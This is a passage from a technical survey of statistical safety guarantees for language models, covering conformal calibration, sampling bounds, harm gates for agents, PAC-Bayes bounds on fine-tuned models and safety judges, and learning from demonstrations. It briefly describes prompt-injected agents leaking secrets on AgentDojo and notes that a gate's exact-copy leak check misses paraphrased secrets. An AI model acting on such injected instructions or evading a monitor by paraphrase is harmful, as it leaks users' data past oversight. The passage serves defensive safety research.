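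The larger problem for safety is that a set with one harmless response and nineteen harmful ones satisfies the theorem. Someone still has to pick the harmless one, and the theorem doesn't bound how often their pick is harmful.

### When no sampled answer is acceptable

Sampling also limits which containment rates are possible. If a model gives an acceptable answer to 60% of questions on the first draw and to 85% within 20 draws, no stopping rule limited to 20 draws can guarantee 90% containment. In such cases, Quach and colleagues' program reports that it found no valid setting.

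*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) does much the same in two stages. It first uses a Clopper-Pearson bound to find the smallest number of draws that keeps the miss rate below α, and abstains if the maximum number is not enough. It then uses conformal risk control to set a filter that removes the acceptable answers in at most a fraction β of the remaining cases. The total miss rate is at most α + β − αβ. With α and β both at 5%, this bound is 9.75%, and five models missed 7.7% to 8.9% of trivia questions.

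To guarantee a higher coverage rate than the model can reach by sampling, the prediction set must sometimes include unsampled responses. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) does this with an extra label, "everything else", which stands for all responses outside the sample. A set with this label is certain to contain the correct answer but, like a vacuous bound, gives the user no information, because it includes all 10^2500 responses.

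How often a set needs this label depends on the missing mass, the probability that the correct answer is not among the responses drawn so far. The Good-Turing method estimates it as N₁/t, where N₁ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once in t draws, because many one-off answers suggest that many more have not turned up yet. Noorani and colleagues derive a similar estimate, 2N₂/t², for how much one more draw would reduce the missing mass, where N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. If 20 draws include four answers that appeared once and three that appeared twice, the estimated missing mass is 20%, and another draw would lower it by about 1.5 percentage points.

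Their program keeps sampling on each prompt until this expected gain falls below a threshold, which they tune to meet an average query budget. Prompts where more samples are likely to help therefore get more. The conformal step then calibrates when to include "everything else", so bad estimates of the missing mass make the sets less informative but do not lower the containment rate.

The table shows how often the sets included the label. The comparison methods are Quach and colleagues' procedure and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen. Both have "everything else" added so that they could reach the target. Noorani and colleagues set their own method's query budget to match that of the other methods.

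| Task | Target containment rate | Quach and colleagues | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School arithmetic | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Reasoning about dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

The models in these experiments, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 8B, are weak by current standards, and a better model would need the label less often. But the tasks also have short answers, which are more likely to repeat. The program groups responses that mean the same thing before counting them, so two wordings of one answer don't count as different. Page-long responses to an open question would mostly differ in meaning as well as wording, so nearly all of them would appear only once, and the estimated missing mass would stay close to 100%.

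Here, the probability that the model produces an acceptable response within the sampling budget replaces K. Developers can measure this probability for an actual model, so it is much more practical than K.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Users usually want one answer, and a set of twenty is awkward to act on. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to return a single response that represents a set too large to list. The set contains every statement that entails the response. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The response is correct exactly when the truth belongs to this set, so a guarantee that the set contains the truth also guarantees that the response is correct. Making the response vaguer enlarges the set, which never has to be written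 out.

The program splits a response into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. For each calibration response, it finds the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is true. Suppose a response contains a true claim with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.7 and a true one with 0.4. The threshold has to be just above 0.7, which also deletes the true claim at 0.4. The program sorts these thresholds and takes the same quantile as before. By the rank argument, a new response filtered at that quantile will contain no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

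When Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4, the share of responses with no false claims rose from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, and most of the original claims remained. How many remain depends on the model and the scores. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the quality of the result depends on how well the scores identify false claims and how many false claims the original response contains.

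The proof relies on the empty response counting as correct. A program that deletes everything satisfies any target, so readers also need to know how much text remains to interpret the guarantee. The same applies if the labels are about harm instead of truth. With 999 labelled responses and no harmful content left after deletion, the method could certify a harm rate of 0.1%, but it might do so by deleting nearly everything the model writes.

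Deletion also works badly when claims depend on one another, because removing one line of a mathematical proof can make the rest meaningless. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such cases by accounting for the dependencies between claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) leaves responses intact and calibrates which ones the system may return. It multiplies the confidence scores of all the claims in a response and accepts the response only if the product reaches a threshold.

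Some prompts may have no acceptable response, so the system includes abstention as an option that always passes the threshold. Abstention starts with a weight of 10%, and the model's responses share the other 90%. If all 20 sampled responses pass, the system abstains 10% of the time. If only two of the 20 pass, it abstains with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%, and if none pass, it always abstains.

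Raising the threshold can increase the loss on a particular prompt, since it may remove a correct response and leave a false one. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore apply the correction for losses that can increase with the threshold. Their finite-sample theorem covers a system that either picks one of a fixed number of sampled responses or abstains. If the system instead samples directly from the model's conditional distribution, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples per calibration prompt.

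Both methods met their targets in tests on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems with Llama 3.3 70B. On the mathematics problems, claim deletion left very many answers incomplete once the target reached 60%, while the new method kept more of them complete. On the biographies, a language model judge preferred claim deletion's heavily edited responses to the new method's more frequent abstentions.

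The error rate also counts abstentions as error-free, so if a system meets a 10% target by abstaining on 60% of prompts, up to 25% of the answers it gives may contain an error. In the biography experiment, the responses that the new method returned were slightly more likely to contain errors than those left by claim deletion.

All these rates are measured against labels from GPT-5.4, which had the subject's Wikipedia article when it labeled the biographies. False claims that GPT-5.4 missed therefore do not count as errors.

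### How many responses before an unsafe one

A user can ask a model for more than one response to the same prompt, and an attacker can ask for thousands. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies T, the number of responses a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. The paper aims to predict a lower bound L(x) for each prompt x such that T is at least L(x) for 90% of new prompts.

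The main difficulty is that most tests end before anything unsafe happens. After ten harmless samples, the tester knows only that T is greater than ten. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such data censored.

Davidov and colleagues first train a model to predict the distribution of T from the prompt. For calibration, they decide how many responses to sample for each prompt before they see any of them. A prompt gets either enough samples to check its predicted bound, up to a fixed cap, or none at all. Prompts that need many samples are less likely to be chosen, and those that are chosen count for more to make up for it. This is importance weighting again, and large weights again loosen the result. With m calibration prompts and a largest possible weight of γ, the theorem guarantees that the prediction holds for a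 share of new prompts of at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5)·ln(1/δ)/m],

with probability at least 1 − δ. For m = 20,000, δ = 0.05 and a target of 90%, this comes to 86.8% if γ is 1 and 72.5% if γ is 10. A weight of 10 can arise when the cap is 1,000 samples per prompt and the budget allows an average of 100.

In the main experiment, a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed 99,442 half-sentences. A program called Detoxify labelled about 30 million completions as toxic or not. The calibrated predictions held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. As the budget grew, the predictions became higher, which made them more informative.

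Even when the method predicts 1,000 safe responses, its 90% guarantee allows the first response to be unsafe on one prompt in ten. For the average harm rate of a single response, the guarantee establishes only an upper limit of about 10%, which an ordinary test can establish with 29 harmless samples. The method is more useful for comparing prompts, because a low prediction marks a prompt that may need stronger checks, and making a prediction requires no sampling from the language model. However, Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not carry over to groups of prompts selected for their high or low predictions, so a developer cannot assume that 90% of the predictions in the "safe" group are right.

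The theorem allows any dependence among the responses to one prompt, so it can cover an attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the previous ones. But the calibration data must then come from the same kind of attack, and attackers can change their methods once the system is public.

### Routing decisions and multi-step agents

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates when a model should hand a decision to a guardian, which can be a more cautious model or a person. The primary model, built to be helpful or cheap, scores a finite list of possible actions. If one action beats all others by more than a threshold, the system takes it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the actions that scored within the threshold of the best. The loss is the guardian's highest score on the full list minus its highest score among the actions that remained, and conformal risk control keeps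 the average loss below α.

The method needs only a few hundred calibration examples, and on two question-answering benchmarks it was more accurate than random routing at the same cost. As a safety guarantee, it has two weaknesses besides its reliance on the guardian's judgement. First, it requires a list short enough for a model to score every entry, so somebody must already have cut the 10^2500 possible responses down to a few. Second, the loss is relative to that list, so if every action on it is equally dangerous, the gap is zero and the guarantee is satisfied.

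An AI agent takes many actions in a row, and the harm may lie in their combination. For example, an agent might read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note and email the note to an outsider, and each step can look acceptable by itself. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the whole episode as one example. A gate scores each proposed action and stops the episode when a score exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if any harm on a predefined list occurred before the stop, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only make the gate stop sooner, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control applies. The steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way, and the bound does not depend on the number of steps or possible sequences.

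Calibration can give very different results depending on whether harm is counted per step or per episode. If one step in every 20-step episode is harmful, the harm rate is 5% per step but 100% per episode. Yu and colleagues showed this difference on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to divert an agent from its task. Without a gate, harm occurred in 13.3% of episodes with Qwen2.5-14B and 22.5% with Qwen3-14B. Calibrating the rate of harmful steps to 5% left Qwen2.5-14B's episode rate at 13.3%. Calibrating the episode loss to the same target reduced the episode rate to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.1% for Qwen3-14B.

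This safety came mostly from stopping the agents. At the 5% target, the gate stopped nearly every episode of the second model. The first model completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and 0.8% with a gate set to the 2.5% target. These targets are also far too high for serious harm. With 492 calibration episodes, the method cannot certify a rate below about 0.2%.

*G-CARB* is named after a graph that traces where data came from. Its gate uses the graph to decide which earlier steps to consider. On AgentDojo, choosing the same number of steps at random worked about as well. In constructed examples where harmless and harmful episodes differed only in the path the data took, the graph helped the gate avoid unnecessary stops.

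The list of harms is the weakest part of the guarantee. It counts a leak only when the output contains an exact copy of marked text, so an agent can paraphrase a secret without incurring a loss, and nobody has independently checked the labels. The calibration also replays recorded episodes, which works only if the gate does nothing until it stops the agent. If the gate issued warnings, they would change the agent's later actions, and the recordings would no longer represent its behavior. Conformal policy control addresses calibration that changes the policy.

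## PAC-Bayes bounds on fine-tuned language models

Unlike sampling tests and conformal calibration, which need labelled data not used in training, PAC-Bayes bounds use the training data themselves. Because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, these bounds add a penalty to the training error that grows with the information needed to describe the model. The number of possible responses, K, does not appear in the penalty, because the bound is taken over possible models rather than possible responses.

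### Paying for a model by the length of its description

The union bound over M candidates gives each one an equal share, δ/M, of the permitted failure probability δ. The shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, a developer can choose any probability distribution P over models, known as the prior, and give model h the share δ·P(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss of a fixed model on m examples falls below its true loss by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

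true loss ≤ training loss + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

The bound holds even if the prior is inaccurate, though a bad prior makes the penalty larger. Because the inequality holds for all models at once, the developer can choose h by any method, including training a thousand models on the same data and keeping the best.

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) restates the general theorem, which also covers a model drawn at random from a distribution Q. In that case, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P, which measures how far Q is from the prior P, replaces ln(1/P(h)). If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)).

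Compressed file sizes give a convenient prior. If a code assigns each model a bit string, and no string is the beginning of another, then the sum of 2^(−length) over all the strings is at most 1, so these values can serve as prior probabilities. For a model that compresses to C bits, the negative natural log of the prior is about C·ln 2 + 2·ln C, where the second term comes from encoding the file's length. The resulting penalty is roughly 0.6·√(C/m).

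This standard is hard for neural networks to meet. With 500,000 training examples, keeping the penalty at or below 0.1 requires a description of at most about 14,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes. A model with four billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 64 billion bits, which would give a penalty of about 210 on a loss scale that runs from 0 to 1. PAC-Bayes therefore replaces K with the length of the model's description, and nearly all the effort goes into shortening that description.

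### Bounds on next-token loss

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first nonvacuous bounds of this kind for language models in 2023. They bounded the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. To shorten the description, they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and restricted it to a random subspace. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix.

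Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, but the next-token loss is infinite if the model gives the true token a probability of zero. Smoothing the model's predictions fixes this, for example by mixing in a small share α of the uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed ln(V/α), which is about 16 for V = 100,000 and α = 0.01. The bound therefore depends on vocabulary size only through its logarithm, and it does not depend on response length because the loss is measured one token at a time.

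Later work counted individual tokens as data points and extended these bounds to larger models. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the main terms of the current version as

true loss ≤ training loss + c·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√c,

where c is the description length (in bits, times ln 2) divided by the number of training tokens, apart from a small confidence term, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies. The previous best bounds compressed each parameter to 4 bits. With the usual 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of about 50,000, c·ln V is then about 1.5 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). At 1 bit per parameter, close to what Qiu and colleagues achieve, it is about 0.4.

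The method encodes a model by describing how to train it instead of listing its parameters. A student model generates candidate training texts from a random seed that the sender and the receiver share. A teacher, trained on real data, picks one of the candidates, and the student trains on it. The message contains only the index of each pick, which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student at that step. Anyone with the seed and the indices can repeat the student's training exactly without the teacher. The code's length depends on neither the number of parameters nor the randomness of the data. Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

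The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. Writing out the message could also take prohibitively long, but a bound needs only its length, which Qiu and colleagues calculate from the divergences.

A low next-token loss does not imply a low harm rate. Suppose one model never responds harmfully, and a second writes something harmful with probability ε and otherwise behaves like the first, with the choice made once at the start of each response. The second model gives every text at least 1 − ε times the probability that the first gives it, so its total loss on a text is higher by at most −ln(1 − ε). With ε = 0.5 and 500 tokens, that is at most 0.0014 nats per token, which is hundreds of times smaller than the slack in the best bounds. A model that responds harmfully half the time can therefore have almost the same next-token loss as a harmless one. Low loss on web text may even require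 the capacity to write harmful text, because the web contains plenty of it.

### Turning sampling into a fixed function

A bound on harm has to cover the responses that the model itself writes. Earlier compression bounds did not, because they assumed that the model and the example determine the loss, while a language model can give a different response each time. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended them to sampled responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding it when a program confirms its answer, for example by running unit tests on code.

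They separate the randomness from the model with a device known as the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the model gives every token v a score ℓ_v, and software normally samples a token with probability proportional to exp(ℓ_v/τ), where τ is the temperature. The alternative is to draw an independent random number ξ_v for every token from the Gumbel distribution (the distribution of −ln(−ln u) when u is uniform between 0 and 1) and to choose the token with the largest value of

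ℓ_v/τ + ξ_v.

Each token wins with exactly the probability it had before. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the first is ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2. The second wins only if its random number exceeds the first's by more than 2.2, which happens 10% of the time.

A response of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 uses a table of 50 million such numbers. Given a sampled table ξ, the response is a fixed function g(x, ξ; h) of the prompt x, the table and the model h. The distribution of ξ does not depend on the model, so a prompt and its table together form one data point, like a labelled image for an image classifier. The model maps each pair to a single reward between 0 and 1, so the number of possible responses, 10^2500, no longer matters.

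With m training prompts, n sampled responses to each and a reward between 0 and 1, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true reward ≥ measured reward − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)],

where C is the number of bits that describe the fine-tuned model, given the base model. The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is the difference between the training prompts and the whole population of prompts, and the second is the difference between the n sampled responses and the model's average behaviour on the same prompts. Hoeffding's inequality bounds each part, with half of δ assigned to each and shared out among the models according to the prior. The second part uses m·n samples instead of m, which accounts for the factor 1/√n.

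The Gumbel step is necessary only when the same random draws are used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. The first part of the proof works without it because a model's average reward on a given prompt is already a fixed number between 0 and 1. For the second part, Hoeffding's inequality for a single model is enough if the responses are sampled after training has ended.

Zhu and colleagues extend the theorem to models that interact with an environment over several turns. If the environment responds deterministically, as a fixed database does, the whole interaction is still a function of the prompt and the table. The theorem also covers a stochastic environment if its randomness can be written as separate noise that doesn't depend on the model. It doesn't cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time.

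### Fitting the fine-tuning into a kilobyte

The bound depends on the final model and not on how the developer found it. Zhu and colleagues exploit this by training a large adapter first and compressing what it learned afterwards:

1. They train a teacher, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 64, by reinforcement learning.
2. A student, the same base model with a far smaller adapter, writes its own responses, and the teacher provides feedback on every token. This is on-policy distillation.
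3. They round the student's adapter to five possible values and compress the result.

The small adapter is of a type called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v₁₆P₁₆)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and the P_i are random matrices generated from a fixed seed. The receiver can reconstruct all of these from the base model and the seed, so only the 16 numbers v₁ to v₁₆ count towards the description. With 249 such adapters in the model, that makes 3,984 numbers. After rounding and compression they take up less than a kilobyte, and the teachers' adapters are on average almost 15,000 times as large.

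Zhu and colleagues tried ten settings for the number of rounding levels the student uses and kept the best, so the description includes four bits to record that choice. The learning rate adds no bits, even though they selected it by training reward, because reconstructing the final model doesn't require it.

The table gives the training sets and description lengths. The last column gives the total penalty at 95% confidence, calculated from these figures with their formula. About 2.2 percentage points of the penalty are there because they measured the reward on a random sample of 4,096 prompts, with 64 responses each, instead of on every training prompt.

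| Domain | Training prompts | Description length (bits) | Total penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (text to SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured ones and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. They are clearly nonvacuous and show that the model learned something in training that carries over to new prompts. But part of the gain may come from formatting, since the checking programs for general knowledge and database queries also required answers in a particular layout.

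Compression itself reduced accuracy somewhat. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' performance. Outside the database task, distillation and rounding caused a loss of 6 to 11 points, about as much as the statistical penalty.

Both the tiny adapter and the distillation were necessary. When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the bound was 15 points lower on average. A standard LoRA adapter on the 4B model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding, even at rank 1, the smallest possible. On a 2B model, it gave a bound slightly above random guessing but below that model's accuracy before any training.

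Testing the finished student on unused problems would have been simpler and given a better guarantee than the compression bound. Each training run lasted 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems, and the rest had no influence on the model. With 4,096 of the unused problems, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a penalty of about 1.9 points, compared with 10.9 for the compression bound. The compression bound is still valuable for explaining why such training generalises, and it could be useful where training has used all the data.

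### From accuracy to harm

The theorem applies to any reward between 0 and 1, so harm can take the place of error. The most favourable case is one in which the developer samples one response to each of the m training prompts and none is harmful. The square root then disappears. A model with harm rate q gives m harmless responses with probability (1 − q)^m, which is at most exp(−qm). Setting this equal to δ·P(h), as before, gives

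harm rate ≤ (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For the mathematics model, the numerator is 5,355 + 18 + 3, or about 5,376. Dividing by 456,285 gives a certified harm rate of about 1.2%. The next table shows the same calculation for the other domains, along with the number of fresh, independent samples needed to certify the same rate for a finished model by the 3/n rule.

| Domain | Certified harm rate if no training response is harmful | Fresh harmless responses that certify the same rate |
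|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.2% | 255 |
| Programming | 0.47% | 632 |
| General knowledge | 0.59% | 508 |
| Database queries | 0.22% | 1,372 |

These guarantees are real and none depends on K, but they are weak for the effort involved. No unit test can label responses for harm, so somebody has to label all 456,285, yet 255 labels on new prompts would give the same bound. With 456,285 labels on new prompts, the certified harm rate would be about 0.0007%, almost 1,800 times lower.

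A shorter description of the adapter lowers the rate that can be certified, but only to a limit set by the sample size. To certify 0.1% from the same number of prompts, the adapter would have to fit into about 630 bits. At 80 bits, a size researchers have achieved for safety classifiers, the certified rate would be 0.015%. At zero bits, the model is the base model, fixed before the data were collected, and the formula reduces to the 3/n rule. No adapter can be certified at one in a million with this sample size, because even zero bits would require three million harmless responses. The mathematics adapter would require 5.4 billion.

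### Which models and prompts the bound covers

The guarantee holds only for new prompts from the population that supplied the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues also evaluated their students on other domains, and all twelve combinations gave nonvacuous bounds, although three were no better than the base model's accuracy. But these bounds use held-out labelled prompts from the new domain, so they are ordinary test results with no compression term. Neither kind of bound covers an attacker's prompts, because they come from a population that nobody has sampled.

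Even within a domain, the bound's assumptions may not hold. The proof assumes that the base model was fixed before the prompts were drawn. The mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so the base model may have been trained on some of them. If it was, its accuracy on them could be higher than on new problems, and the bound might fail. The database questions cover 16,583 databases, with about 150 questions for each, so a question about a new database does not come from the same population.

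All the experiments use a 4B model, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the necessary compression works for much larger models without losing reward. The base model doesn't count towards the description, so its size is not itself an obstacle. But it is unclear whether useful safety training for a large model can fit into a few thousand bits. Developers normally update far more than that, which makes the bound vacuous.

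Than and Phan (2025) make a related criticism in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, that the earlier language-model bounds apply to compressed versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 and not to the models people use. Their alternative divides the input space into regions and uses the number of training examples in each, together with the training error. For one large image classifier with a 20% validation error, it certified an error of at most 30%. They tested it on image classifiers, not on text generation.

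Bazinet and colleagues offer another way to certify an unmodified model. They train a compressible surrogate, bound its error, and add a bound on how often it disagrees with the original model, which they estimate from unlabelled data. This works well for classifiers, including a version of GPT-2 that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, but it is hard to extend to open-ended responses. Two models will rarely write the same page of text, so counting every difference as a disagreement gives a bound close to 1. Counting only differences in harmfulness requires harm labels for the original model's responses, and a developer who has those labels can bound the original model's harm rate directly.

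### Prompts as hypotheses

Developers often adapt a model without changing its weights, by searching for a better instruction to put before the user's input. Each candidate instruction is a token sequence, so with a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L possible prompts of length L. This very large number, which elsewhere counts the possible outputs, is here the size of the hypothesis class, and the bound depends on its logarithm, L log V.

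Under a uniform prior, a prompt of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V has a complexity penalty of L·ln V, or 11.5 nats per token when V is 100,000. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) build on a 2023 idea by Akinwande and colleagues and use a language model as the prior, so that natural wording gets a smaller penalty than gibberish. They searched for prompts that Gemini 2.0 Flash could use to classify online comments as hate speech or not. When the prior was conditioned on a short description of the task, the penalty for "Is this hate speech?" was 17.4 nats. Under a uniform prior it would be nearly 58 nats if the question is five tokens long.

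For this prompt, the bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 46.8%, with 90% confidence and only a few hundred labelled examples. Its test error was 11.2%. When the search optimized only training accuracy, it produced a 30-word question with a complexity penalty of 83 nats and a bound above 100%. Searching for the lowest bound therefore favours short, ordinary wording. This may also help in practice, since the short prompt had a lower test error than the long one (11.2% against 14.1%), but the confidence intervals overlap.

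Madras and colleagues note that the bound isn't low enough to be useful yet. Akinwande and colleagues obtained a bound within a few percentage points of the test error on image classification, but they used far more data. Both tasks have few possible answers, although the theory would apply equally to prompts that make a model write harmless text. At 2.8 nats per word, the rate for the long question, a 500-word system prompt comes to about 1,400 nats. If a developer tuned it on 100,000 inputs and saw no harmful response, the bound would certify a harm rate of at most about 1.4%. This is similar to the result for the mathematics adapter, for the same reason.

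### Bounds for models that judge other models

The most direct application to safety so far is to judges, models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five existing safety classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four public datasets. They kept the weights, system prompt and sampling settings of the generator (the model being judged) fixed, and bounded how often the judge's label is wrong.

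A judge's adapter can be extremely small because the base model can already recognise most harmful content. In the smallest case, TinyLoRA uses one number per layer. For a model with 32 layers, these numbers take 64 bits after rounding, but the scale factors needed to convert them back take another 512. In a variant called LoRA-GT, Lamb and colleagues replace the 32 scale factors with one shared 16-bit factor, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. They also lower the bounds by about 1.5 percentage points on average by using a tighter PAC-Bayes inequality than the square-root form.

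The table shows the range over the five judges.

| Dataset | Labelled training examples | Certified error rate of the judge | Measured error rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% |

On the largest dataset, the guarantee is within two percentage points of the judge's measured error rate, so more data or better compression could hardly improve it. Standard LoRA adapters had lower error rates (14% to 15% on BeaverTails), but their bounds were vacuous on every dataset.

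Lamb and colleagues also compared their bounds with those from held-out data. The held-out bound was tighter once about 10% of the examples were set aside on the two small datasets, or about 1% on Aegis. With smaller held-out sets, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. Its advantage is therefore greatest when a developer has too few labeled examples to set aside even a tenth of them.

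If the system withholds every response that the judge flags, a harmful response reaches the user only when the judge wrongly labels it safe. The rate of delivered harm is therefore at most the judge's error rate, so a bound on that error rate also bounds harm. For the BeaverTails population, whose responses come from the older model Alpaca-7B, this guarantees that at most 17% to 23% of prompts lead to a delivered harmful response, depending on the judge. A new generator changes the population, so the bound must be recomputed on labelled responses from that generator.

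This argument becomes less useful as the generator gets safer. If only 0.1% of responses are harmful, a judge that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.1%, while a judge that catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones has an error rate of about 1%. The second judge's certificate is therefore about ten times worse, even though it misses no harmful responses. A useful guarantee for rare harm would have to bound missed harmful responses separately from false alarms.

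## Learning from correct demonstrations

PAC-Bayes bounds on harm need someone to label responses as harmful or harmless. Developers often have a different kind of data, prompts each paired with a good response from an expert, which they use to train language models in supervised fine-tuning. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study what these data can guarantee. The learner sees m prompts, drawn independently from one population, each with one correct response. It must then answer new prompts, and any correct response is accepted. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in method or wording.

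An unknown reward function gives each correct response a 1 and each incorrect one a 0. A reward function "accepts" the responses it gives a 1. The goal is to learn a policy whose average reward is at most ε below that of the demonstrator, the person or model that wrote the demonstrations. The learner never observes rewards, even for its own responses. For safety, "correct" could mean harmless, or both helpful and harmless.

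### Two assumptions

Demonstrations carry no information about new prompts unless the developer assumes some connection between them. The demonstrator-class assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set Π of policies, which requires the developer to model how experts write. The reward-class assumption is that the true reward function belongs to a known set R. The developer then has to model only what makes a response correct, and the demonstrator may choose among correct responses in any way.

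Supervised fine-tuning normally uses maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. If Π contains the demonstrator and the demonstrator is always correct, this policy's error rate is at most 6·ln(2|Π|/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of possible responses, K, doesn't appear in this bound either, but Π may have to be enormous to contain the demonstrator.

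Suppose a prompt has c correct responses. An expert who is always correct might choose uniformly at random from any non-empty subset of them, which allows 2^c − 1 different policies. With 1,000 prompts and ten correct responses to each, there are about 10^3010 such policies, all consistent with a single reward function. If a prompt for page-long text has 2^500 correct responses, even the logarithm of the number of subsets is about 2 × 10^150. Experts can also choose unevenly, which makes the number of possible policies infinite.

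A small class of demonstrator policies always yields a small class of reward functions. Each policy defines a reward function that accepts exactly the responses the policy might give, so |Π| policies yield at most |Π| reward functions. If the demonstrator is always correct, a learner that does well under the reward function built from the demonstrator's policy also does well under the true one. The converse fails because a small reward class can require an infinite demonstrator class. Joshi and colleagues call the reward-class assumption weaker for this reason, and their argument applies only to demonstrators that are always correct.

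### How maximum likelihood can fail

In a simple example, one prompt has two candidate reward functions. The function r₁ accepts a response y* and 99 others, while r₂ accepts y* and 100 entirely different ones. The true reward function is r₂, and the demonstrator always responds with y*. Maximum likelihood requires a policy for each candidate, and a natural choice is to pick uniformly among the responses that candidate accepts. The policy for r₁ then gives y* with probability 1/100, and the policy for r₂ with probability 1/101. After m demonstrations the likelihoods are (1/100)^m and (1/101)^m, so maximum likelihood selects the policy for r₁, which is wrong 99% of the time. More demonstrations only increase the likelihood ratio in favor of that policy. Always responding with y* would have been correct under both candidates.

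A real language model could avoid this failure by learning to repeat y*. Joshi and colleagues give another example for richer sets of policies. Every prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Of the two candidate reward functions, the true one accepts only A and the other accepts both, so every demonstration is an A. A policy that gives A on the prompts in the data and B on all others has the highest possible likelihood, but if the population of prompts is large, it is wrong on nearly all new ones. Maximum likelihood doesn't have to select this policy, but it doesn't favour a better one either. The example therefore rules out a guarantee based only on likelihood and a small reward class. It isn't evidence that supervised fine-tuning fails in practice, because neural networks usually generalise more sensibly than this policy does.

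### A learner that hedges between reward functions

An obvious fix is to discard every reward function that rejects a demonstration and give the response that most of the remaining functions accept. If all of them accept some response, that response is correct. If no response is acceptable to all of them, the next demonstration eliminates at least one. This rule therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, but for some classes it makes about |R|/2, which is far too many.

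Joshi and colleagues get down to a logarithm with a small change:

1. Give every reward function in R a weight of 1.
2. For each prompt, return the response for which the reward functions that accept it have the largest total weight.
3. After seeing the demonstration, set the weight of every reward function that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every reward function that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own response.

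In step 4, the learner doesn't know whether its response was wrong, but if it was, the true reward function is among those that gain weight.

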